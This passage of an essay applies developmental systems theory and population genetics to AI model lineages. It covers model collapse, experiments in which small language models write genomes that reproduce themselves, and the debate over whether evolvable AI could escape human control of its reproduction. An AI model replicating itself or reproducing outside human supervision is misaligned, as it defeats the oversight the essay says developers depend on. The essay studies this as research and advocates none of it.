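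Under *Lamarckian* evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns and passes on what it learned:

f_new = f + λ(p − f)

With λ = 0.1, the lineage closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, and the population adapts in 22 generations. Under *agent-directed* evolution, an individual generates variants of itself, an evaluator picks the best, and learning then improves that one. Adaptation takes 6.2 generations with a single variant per generation, which closes at most half the gap, and 3.9 generations with ten variants.

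In the example, Lamarckian evolution has a faster long-run rate than Darwinian evolution only if λ exceeds about 0.078. λ combines how much individuals learn with how faithfully they pass it on. If the two multiply, a lineage that closes half the gap and transmits a fifth of the improvement has a λ of 0.1, as does one that closes a fifth and transmits half. Perfect transmission would raise λ to 0.5 in the first lineage but only to 0.2 in the second.

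Lo and Zhao keep the evaluator outside the inherited variable and the same in every generation. If its target value of f is wrong, the lineage converges on that value, and generating more variants only speeds this up. Selection among lineages can still correct the population, since the real environment determines reproduction, but this is slow when the error is small. A laboratory that uses an older model to grade its successors, by contrast, would pass on the evaluator and any errors in it.

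### Knowledge as a gene pool

In Gilestro's simulation, a model's knowledge is a list of 1,000 items, each with a frequency, like the variants of a gene in a population. To make a child, the program draws n samples from the parent's output, adds m samples of real data, and sets the child's frequencies to those in the combined sample. This is the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of chance in population genetics, except that the individuals are, unusually, training examples, and the population is everything one model learns from. Dalla Riva instead treats a whole model as an individual.

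Without real data, items disappear by chance, as rare surnames do in a small village. Diversity H, the probability that two random samples are different items, shrinks by a fraction 1/n per generation on average. With real data it settles at a level that depends on the diversity of the real data, H*. When m is much smaller than n,

H ≈ H* · 2m/(2m + 1)

One real example per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve about 95 percent, however much model-written text that generation inherits. Keeping a particular rare item takes more real data. If the item appears in one real example in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 real examples has only a 63 percent chance of including it.

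This result matters for the idea that only replicators count in heredity, because the source of real data determines how much variety the lineage keeps, even though it never changes and is not a copy of anything in the lineage.

Trained networks follow the simulation only roughly, because each kind of network has its own bias. The generators of text-like sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, which slowed the loss of variety. An image generator concentrated on common items, and its thirty kinds of handwritten digit shrank to one within fifteen generations. Adding about 10 percent real digits preserved all thirty kinds. What a child model inherits from a sample therefore depends on the architecture that learns from it.

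For language models, Gilestro treats weights and data as separate channels. Three lineages share a frozen base model with 1.5 billion weights, and each keeps its skills in an adapter. In each of six generations, a child starts from its parent's adapter and trains on 300 examples of a new skill and 150 examples of older ones. Lineages that never merged their adapters finished with an average accuracy of about 80 percent, while those that had to merge with a contemporary in every generation fell to 27 percent. Replacing verified examples with ones the models had generated gave 31 percent, so the old examples did not cause the drop. Merging with an ancestor from three generations earlier gave 66 percent.

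Gilestro concludes that the unit of inheritance is a *convention*, a way of answering a class of questions, more than a set of weights. The main evidence comes from merging pairs of parent models that had learned either compatible or contradictory conventions. In a contradictory pair, for example, one model might answer a two-way choice with "yes" or "no" and the other with "1" or "2". Across 39 pairs, the damage from merging correlated with how often the parents disagreed (0.45), but hardly at all with how similar their weight changes were.

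This is good evidence that conventions affect whether two models can combine, but weaker evidence that conventions are what lineages inherit, because the adapter and the old examples carry the conventions from parent to child. Similarly, a difference in jaw shape may make crosses between two dog breeds unhealthy, even though jaw shape is not the hereditary material.

### Who controls reproduction?

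Gilestro points out that whoever runs a population of models sets the criterion for success, whereas nobody sets one for organisms. In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask what would happen if people lost that control. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments.

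Müller and his co-authors expect evolvable AI to evolve quickly because it would inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of relying on lucky mutations, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute. The technology site Stuff describes another route, in which a language model works out what it needs to replicate and incorporates code that does it, as bacteria take up useful genes from one another. Müller and his co-authors accept that control like a breeder's makes catastrophe less likely, and they want human control of AI reproduction to be centralized and complete.

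The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that evolving under selection does not by itself make AI selfish, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. The argument builds on Friederich and Boudry's *The Selfish Machine* (2025), which compares AI to domesticated animals. Developers choose which systems get successors, and they can choose docile ones. The process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. Boudry reports in *What Does AI Want?* that PNAS later published a shorter version as a commentary, with a brief reply from the original authors.

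*The Selfish Machine* and Müller and colleagues both distinguish controlled from uncontrolled reproduction, and *The Selfish Machine* concedes that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. The two sides differ mainly over how close uncontrolled reproduction is.

However, it is easier to control which individuals reproduce than what they pass on. Dog breeders decide which animals mate, but they have spread hereditary diseases along with the looks they wanted. Laboratories can likewise pass on hidden faults from the models they choose to build on.

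### Language models that reproduce

Hintze investigated how far language models can reproduce themselves. In the basic design, the genome is a 1,791-character text that serves as both a program and training data. When run, the program writes the code that builds and trains a new network. The network trains on the same text and learns to output it. That output is the next genome, and copying errors are the mutations.

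One lineage ran for three generations, and in each, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring texts were exact copies. None of the texts with errors worked, since almost any change breaks a program. After Hintze added passages that the program ignores, one text was copied with "ever" changed to "evs." and still worked. All 20 of its offspring had the same change, so the genome passes the altered-copy test in this set-up.

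The genome does not copy itself alone. An environment that Hintze calls "the box" does much of the work:

- it supplies the interpreter that runs the program and the computing power for training;
- it prompts the new network with a fixed phrase and samples the reply one character at a time;
- it sets the sampling temperature, which affects how often the network makes mistakes;
- it decides how many offspring each model may have and draws the next generation from them.

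The first genome also came from outside, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it. Hintze replies that no organism makes everything it needs, and that viruses depend on their hosts for nearly all their machinery.

The box's rules can determine whether a lineage survives. Two populations of 100 began with the same genome, which was deliberately made poor at copying itself. In one, every model had the same computing budget and could use what was left after training to produce offspring. The share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 percent in 16 generations. In the other, the box selected parents for using little computing in training. A mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 places, but its offspring could not reproduce, and the population was extinct by generation 18. The difference between the two populations came from the rule, although Waters could still say that the genome made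 the actual difference within each one, because all its models shared the same box.

Text and weights can also exchange roles. In another design, the weights are the genome, and the text they produce is a program that copies those weights with small random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, and none adapted far. At the highest rate, most died out, and twelve stopped evolving because their programs had disabled the mutation step and copied the weights exactly, leaving no variation for selection. In these experiments, the copying procedure, not the material itself, determines whether text or weights are inherited.

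The last design uses a real pretrained model with 0.6 billion weights, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Hintze distilled it into a child that started with random weights, and also trained the child on the genome. After about a billion tokens, most of the child's own offspring genomes worked. After two billion, the child had recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on a set of benchmarks. The child inherited the program almost completely but much less of the knowledge, so no single figure describes how well it inherited from its parent.

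### When one heredity value is not enough

A simple case shows what goes wrong. Suppose a model's lead over the population average on some test is the sum of two parts, one due to its data and one due to its weights. The laboratory reuses most of its data, so a successor keeps 90 percent of the first part. Further training overwrites much of what was distinctive in the weights, so it keeps 20 percent of the second. If the two parts vary independently, heritability, the slope relating offspring to parents, is

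h² = (0.9·V_data + 0.2·V_weights) / (V_data + V_weights)

where each V is the variance of that part across the population. With equal variances, h² is 0.55.

Suppose two models each score 10 points above average, one entirely because of its data and the other entirely because of its weights. A heritability of 0.55 predicts that the successors of both will lead by 5.5 points, but the actual lead is 9 points for the first model's successor and 2 for the second's.

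Averaging over many parents hides the problem for only one generation. Suppose the laboratory selects a group with an average lead of 10 points, half from each part, and then stops selecting.

| Generation | Lead from data | Lead from weights | Actual lead | Lead predicted with 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected parents | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| First | 4.50 | 1.00 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Second | 4.05 | 0.20 | 4.25 | 3.03 |
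| Third | 3.65 | 0.04 | 3.69 | 1.66 |

The prediction is exact at first but falls to less than half the true figure by the third generation. The part of the lead due to weights fades quickly, and what remains is mostly due to data, which passes on well. The assumption that the next generation depends only on the trait's current value therefore fails. h² also changes with the laboratory's methods. If the laboratory began training successors from scratch, the weights would contribute nothing and h² would fall to 0.45.

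A single variable is adequate when both resources are inherited at the same rate or when only one of them varies. It also suits Lo and Zhao, who compare how fast three mechanisms work regardless of what carries the behaviour. To trace a trait through a particular lineage, researchers would need at least one variable for each resource that is inherited at its own rate.

Even that assumes the contributions are additive. In Tang and colleagues' experiments on animal preferences, the teacher's and student's contributions multiplied. If data and weights combined this way, a successor could keep all of its parent's data advantage and still lose the whole lead, because it lacked the weights that made the data useful.

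## Does developmental systems theory explain anything about AI lineages?

Ordinary statistics, without developmental systems theory, leads to the conclusion that a lineage needs a separate variable for each resource and that the resources interact. The theory's critics in biology have long made this point, and they add that the theory gives working scientists nothing to do. If they are right about organisms, the theory is unlikely to do better with AI models.

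### What the critics object to

In *The Ontogeny of Information*, Oyama anticipated the complaint that she was beating a dead horse, imagining an exasperated reader who protests that everyone knows development is a matter of interaction. She replied that the horse kept coming back as a phantom. She wanted a "stake-in-the-heart move" against the idea that information exists before the interactions that produce an organism. The philosopher Philip Kitcher answers her in "Battling the Undead", an essay in *In Mendel's Mirror*.

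Kitcher agrees that genetic determinism keeps returning, but blames hasty biologists rather than a flaw in their idea of causation. Biologists' main tool is the *norm of reaction*, a graph of how a trait varies with the environment for a fixed genotype. In its crudest form, genetic determinism is the claim that this graph is flat. Researchers can refute that claim by studying more environments, without a new theory of development. Their mistake is to assume they have already accounted for every relevant factor. Some factors outside the DNA are known to matter and others are known not to, but many usually remain unidentified or untested.

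Betker's claim about datasets has the same form, with the dataset in place of the genotype. It implies that, for a given dataset, behaviour does not vary with architecture once the network is large enough. An engineer can test this by training more architectures on the same dataset, without taking a position on parity.

Kitcher also defends the scientific practice of isolating causes. If an effect depends on several factors, researchers may pick any one of them and study how the effect depends on it while the others vary. He calls this "causal democracy", a phrase that Griesemer used in a different sense. The principle gives genes no special place, but it lets researchers study them separately, since nobody can consider everything at once.

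The geneticist Richard Lewontin had argued that organisms and environments depend on each other too closely for this. A stone in a garden is part of the environment of a thrush, which breaks snails on it, but not of a phoebe, which gathers grass nearby for its nest. Kitcher answers that the stone was there before either bird arrived, so a researcher can still move it and see what happens, even though its relevance depends on the bird. Similarly, a web page in Thai may be useless to a network whose tokenizer handles Thai badly, but an engineer can add or remove the page whichever tokenizer the network uses.

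A more damaging complaint is that the theory offers nothing "that aspiring researchers can put to work". In a footnote, Kitcher asks for specific models of interesting problems, such as a developmental systems analysis of the early fruit fly embryo. Sterelny's question about Elvis Presley raises a related worry, that a theory that allows for every influence gives researchers no way to choose which ones to examine. Griffiths and Hochman report that in 2003 the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Clark Barrett called the theory "useless as a scientific theory" because it makes no specific predictions.

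### How its defenders answer

Griffiths, in *The Fearless Vampire Conservator*, replies that people can accept interaction in principle and still reason as if genes worked alone, because they think of genes as instructions. If we call a gene a switch, we expect its effect to change with the system around it, just as a light switch stops being a light switch when someone wires it to a fan. But an instruction keeps its meaning even when nobody obeys it, so if we call the same gene an instruction to develop some trait, any other outcome looks like interference. Nest temperature helps determine a crocodile's sex much as the SRY gene does in mammals, but only the gene sounds like an instruction.

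There is a little evidence that this way of speaking affects how biologists think. In 1999, Griffiths and Karola Stotz surveyed 81 biologists in Australia. Those with experience in developmental biology were much less likely than molecular biologists to define a gene as a carrier of heritable information. Molecular biologists without that experience also tended to ignore a DNA sequence's surroundings when judging whether two sequences were the same gene. Griffiths calls the result preliminary and accepts that it does not show whether either attitude causes the other.

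This is a fair answer to the charge that everyone already accepts interaction, as long as people actually make the mistake. In AI, Betker's remark that "nothing else" matters is one example, but one blog post does not show how common the mistake is among engineers.

Griffiths answers the charge that developmental systems theory gives researchers nothing to do by arguing that Kitcher overlooked developmental psychobiology, which uses experiments to find out how genetic and environmental causes interact as behaviour develops. Gottlieb's work on ducklings belongs to this field, and developmental systems theory is largely an attempt to state the field's core ideas. *Resources for developmental ecological psychology* describes Gottlieb's own framework, *probabilistic epigenesis*, in which development emerges from influences that act on one another at every level from genes to social life, rather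 than following a predetermined course. Grossi and colleagues apply the developmental systems approach to research on sex and gender.

This tradition shows that good research can proceed on the theory's assumptions, but it is weaker evidence that the theory guides research, because Gottlieb published his finding about the call's rate three years before Oyama's book appeared. His suspicion that embryos learn from their own voices is stronger evidence, since it supports the claim that the approach draws attention to neglected causes. That is useful when so many factors remain untested, but researchers cannot use the approach to predict which of them will matter.

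Griffiths grants that Kitcher's complaint has "real substance" when the subject is evolution rather than development, though he regards work on epigenetic inheritance and niche construction as a partial vindication. This concession matters for AI lineages because asking what a successor inherits is closer to studying evolution than to studying how one duckling develops.

The two sides hardly disagree about isolating causes. Gottlieb isolated one when he silenced his embryos, and Griffiths does not object to graphs that vary two causes and hold the rest constant. Griffiths and Hochman call their approach "tactical" black-boxing, ignoring part of a system provisionally and for a practical reason.

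*The Organism as a System*, a paper on the biologist Paul Weiss, argues that genes and molecules may be the wrong level to study, just as physicists learn nothing more about a gas by following each molecule. But a gas contains an enormous number of similar molecules, whereas a tokenizer, a data filter and instructions for human raters are few and different from one another, and an engineer often needs to know which of them caused a fault.

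Griffiths and Hochman answer the charge that developmental systems theory is empty by describing it as a framework, like the gene's-eye view of evolution, that makes general rather than specific predictions. Two of these are that development has no single locus of control and that the impact of any cause depends on the state of the whole system. Both could be false of a particular model family, so they are not empty. But Waters and Weber could have expected the same results from the crossed experiments on animal preferences. A narrower version of the charge therefore still holds: the theory does not predict which resource matters for a given trait, or how much.

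### Three practical questions

The theory would be useful if it helped a laboratory make better decisions. The next table compares its answers to three practical questions with those of two simplified rivals: a weights-first engineer, who looks for a model's traits in its weights, and a data-first engineer, who looks for them in its training data. The answers in the last column extend the theory to cases its authors did not discuss.

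| Question | Weights-first | Data-first | Developmental systems theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must a laboratory preserve to recreate a lost model? | The weights file | The dataset | All the resources that produced it and their arrangement, including working practices |
| Why does a trait persist after new weights replace the old ones? | It should not, unless the new model learned from the old one's outputs | The data that taught it are still in use | Recurring resources rebuild it, and several may each be able to do so alone |
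| Where should engineers intervene to remove a trait from all successors? | In the weights | In the dataset | In whatever rebuilds the trait each time, which may differ between successors |

### Recreating a lost model

If one copy of the weights survives, the weights-first answer is clearly the best, although the copy will behave like the original only under similar conditions. Those conditions include its standing instructions, which strongly affected the animal preferences that Nief and colleagues measured.

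A weights-first engineer can treat such instructions as part of the standard conditions, as defenders of gene-centered explanations do with environments. Griffiths and Gray objected that most acorns rot, so the usual environment cannot be the standard one for an oak's genes. Kitcher suggested that a standard environment for a gene affecting roots might be one in which the tree grows roots at all. Standard conditions are easier to identify for AI because a developer knows which instructions a model normally runs with.

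If every copy of a model is gone, what is needed to replace it depends on how close the replacement has to be. Similar overall test scores probably require only the dataset and the recipe, since most of the repeated Pythia runs reached similar scores with different seeds. Reproducing fine detail requires more, since using a different number of chips was enough to weaken the transfer of preferences in Tang and colleagues' rerun of Pythia.

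That result favours a longer list over the dataset alone, but it gives little support to developmental systems theory. Engineers can explain the result by rounding errors, and they could not have used the theory to work out that they should record the number of chips rather than the temperature of the room.

The theory's most distinctive prediction is about working practices. If they are part of what produces a model, a team with every file and access to the original engineers should recreate the model's typical traits better than a team with only the files. This prediction could easily be wrong, and the attempt to rebuild LLaMA's training data gives it little support. If several such pairs of teams were compared and the two teams in each pair did equally well, the engineers' unwritten knowledge would not count as part of what produces a model. A defender could reply that the files already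 contain that knowledge, but then the theory would make no prediction here.

### A trait that outlives the weights

Suppose an assistant apologizes too often, and so does its successor, which the laboratory trained from scratch without using the older model's outputs. The weights-first view can explain this only as coincidence. A data-first engineer would look for apologies in the training data. A developmental systems theorist would look at other resources too, expecting that more than one might be enough to produce the habit.

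In this invented case, either the old post-training data or the old instructions to raters can produce it:

| Post-training data | Instructions to raters | Too many apologies? |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Yes |
| New | Old | Yes |
| Old | New | Yes |
| New | New | No |

An engineer who replaces only the data sees no change, and still sees none after restoring the data and replacing only the instructions. It would be a natural mistake to conclude that neither matters, and Lehrman warned about the same mistake in deprivation experiments.

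Checking every combination soon takes too many runs. Ten suspected resources give 10 single replacements, 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all. A method that takes only 11 runs is to replace all ten, then restore each old version in turn while the other nine stay replaced. This identifies every resource that can produce the habit alone in the new setting. It misses cases in which two resources produce the habit only together. Single replacements also miss such cases if a second pair can produce it too.

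The theory changes what people expect here. A data-first engineer who has cleaned the data thoroughly should expect the habit to disappear, while a developmental systems theorist should expect some habits to survive new weights and new data. The theorist's expectation would be wrong if cleaning the data removed every such habit that laboratories investigated. However, people could reach the same expectation without the theory. Geneticists often disable a gene and find that another performs its function, and any statistician would recommend testing combinations.

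More specifically, developmental systems theory warns against answering a question about how a trait develops with an account of why it evolved. Robert Lickliter and Thomas Berry named this mistake the *phylogeny fallacy* in 1990, and Griffiths and Hochman discuss it. "Users preferred apologetic models" may explain why a laboratory kept the habit, but it does not explain how a network with new random weights comes to apologize. Someone who confuses the two might change the laboratory's goals, expecting the next model to apologize less, and find that it apologizes as much as the last.

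### Removing a trait from every successor

Correcting a model's weights can reach successors made by continued training, but generally not those trained from scratch. Those can be reached by correcting the training data, which generally doesn't help successors that start from the uncorrected weights. Only a correction to the weights reaches outsiders who build on published weights without using the laboratory's data or code.

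Moonshot tried the data-first approach when it cut security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test by 9.5 points. This was an *ablation*, an experiment in which engineers remove one component and measure the effect. Calling the security material a developmental resource adds nothing to Moonshot's result.

The theory becomes more useful when someone wants to apply the result to the next model. Griffiths argues that thinking of genes as instructions encourages people to assume that a gene makes the same difference in every environment. An engineer who thinks of the cuts as an instruction not to hack might similarly expect them to have the same effect in every successor. Whether they do is measurable:

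interaction = (drop in the successor's score) − (drop in K3.1 Pro's score)

The interaction would be 0 if the same cuts lowered the score of a model trained from scratch by 9.5 points, and 20.5 if they lowered it by 30 points. A developmental systems theorist should expect interactions of some size to be common, and would be wrong if they were usually close to 0. However, the size of the interaction depends on the scale. In K3.1 Pro, the cuts doubled the share of unsolved tasks. If they also doubled it in a model that failed 30 percent of tasks without the cuts, that model's score would fall by 30 points, so there would be an interaction when measured in points but none when measured as a ratio of unsolved tasks.

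When a trait can pass to new models by several routes, the theory suggests changing each route and then testing every new model again. A laboratory might correct the weights it builds on, remove the relevant data, and replace an older model that scores its successors' answers. This is sensible, but it takes more work than a single correction. One correction could be enough if all the successors are made by further training one set of weights and the trait never arises anew.

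### The middle position

A theorist can keep extended inheritance, give up strict parity and rank causes by measuring them. Shea's weaker parity thesis comes close to this position. The position depends on researchers being able to compare causes even when many act together, an assumption that Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez (2021) defend in *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*. They think much of the dispute over interaction rests on the mistaken belief that complexity rules out such comparisons.

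Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, argued that when causes interact, nobody can divide one individual's trait among them, but they can sometimes divide the differences in that trait across a population. Similarly, it makes no sense to say that 60 percent of one model's politeness came from its data, but a laboratory with twenty models could estimate how much of the variation in their politeness came from variation in their data.

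Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez recount that the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner tested the claims of the theory's supporters against research on *C. elegans*, a small, well-studied worm, with mixed results. He accepted causal parity in the sense that no worm researcher thinks genes act alone. He questioned the claims that the effects of genes and environment can't be separated and that traits would be unpredictable even to someone who knew everything about both. He also thought genes still come first as a starting point for research.

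Kitcher makes a similar point about addiction. Researchers begin with genes because they know how to sequence DNA, and the genes may lead them to brain chemistry and then to the environment. A laboratory could likewise begin with data because data are easy to vary, without claiming that data matter most.

Starting with the causes that are convenient to study can distort the results, though. Kitcher observes that researchers could study how harsh surroundings raise levels of violence across many genotypes, but that there has been little demand for such work, partly because the findings might show a need for expensive social programmes. AI laboratories also have reasons to measure some causes and neglect others. They can compare two data mixtures in small models within days, whereas a trial of two approval rules would need several teams and many months. A ranking that covers only measured causes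 could easily make the others look unimportant. The middle position therefore still needs the theory's long list of causes, if only to record which ones nobody has tested.

Ranking whole systems of inheritance is more controversial. Sterelny proposed judging them by what he called "Hoyle criteria". In *Critical Notice*, Griesemer, Haber and colleagues find problems with his proposal and favour a robust approach to extended heredity. In AI, a useful ranking would have to specify the trait, the population of models and how the laboratory makes successors.

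Such rankings are only worth the effort if they last. If a laboratory's ranking stayed much the same for several generations, engineers could use it to decide what to preserve and what to correct. If every new recipe changed the order, they would have to measure again for each model, and the old ranking would be of little use except for choosing which causes to test first.
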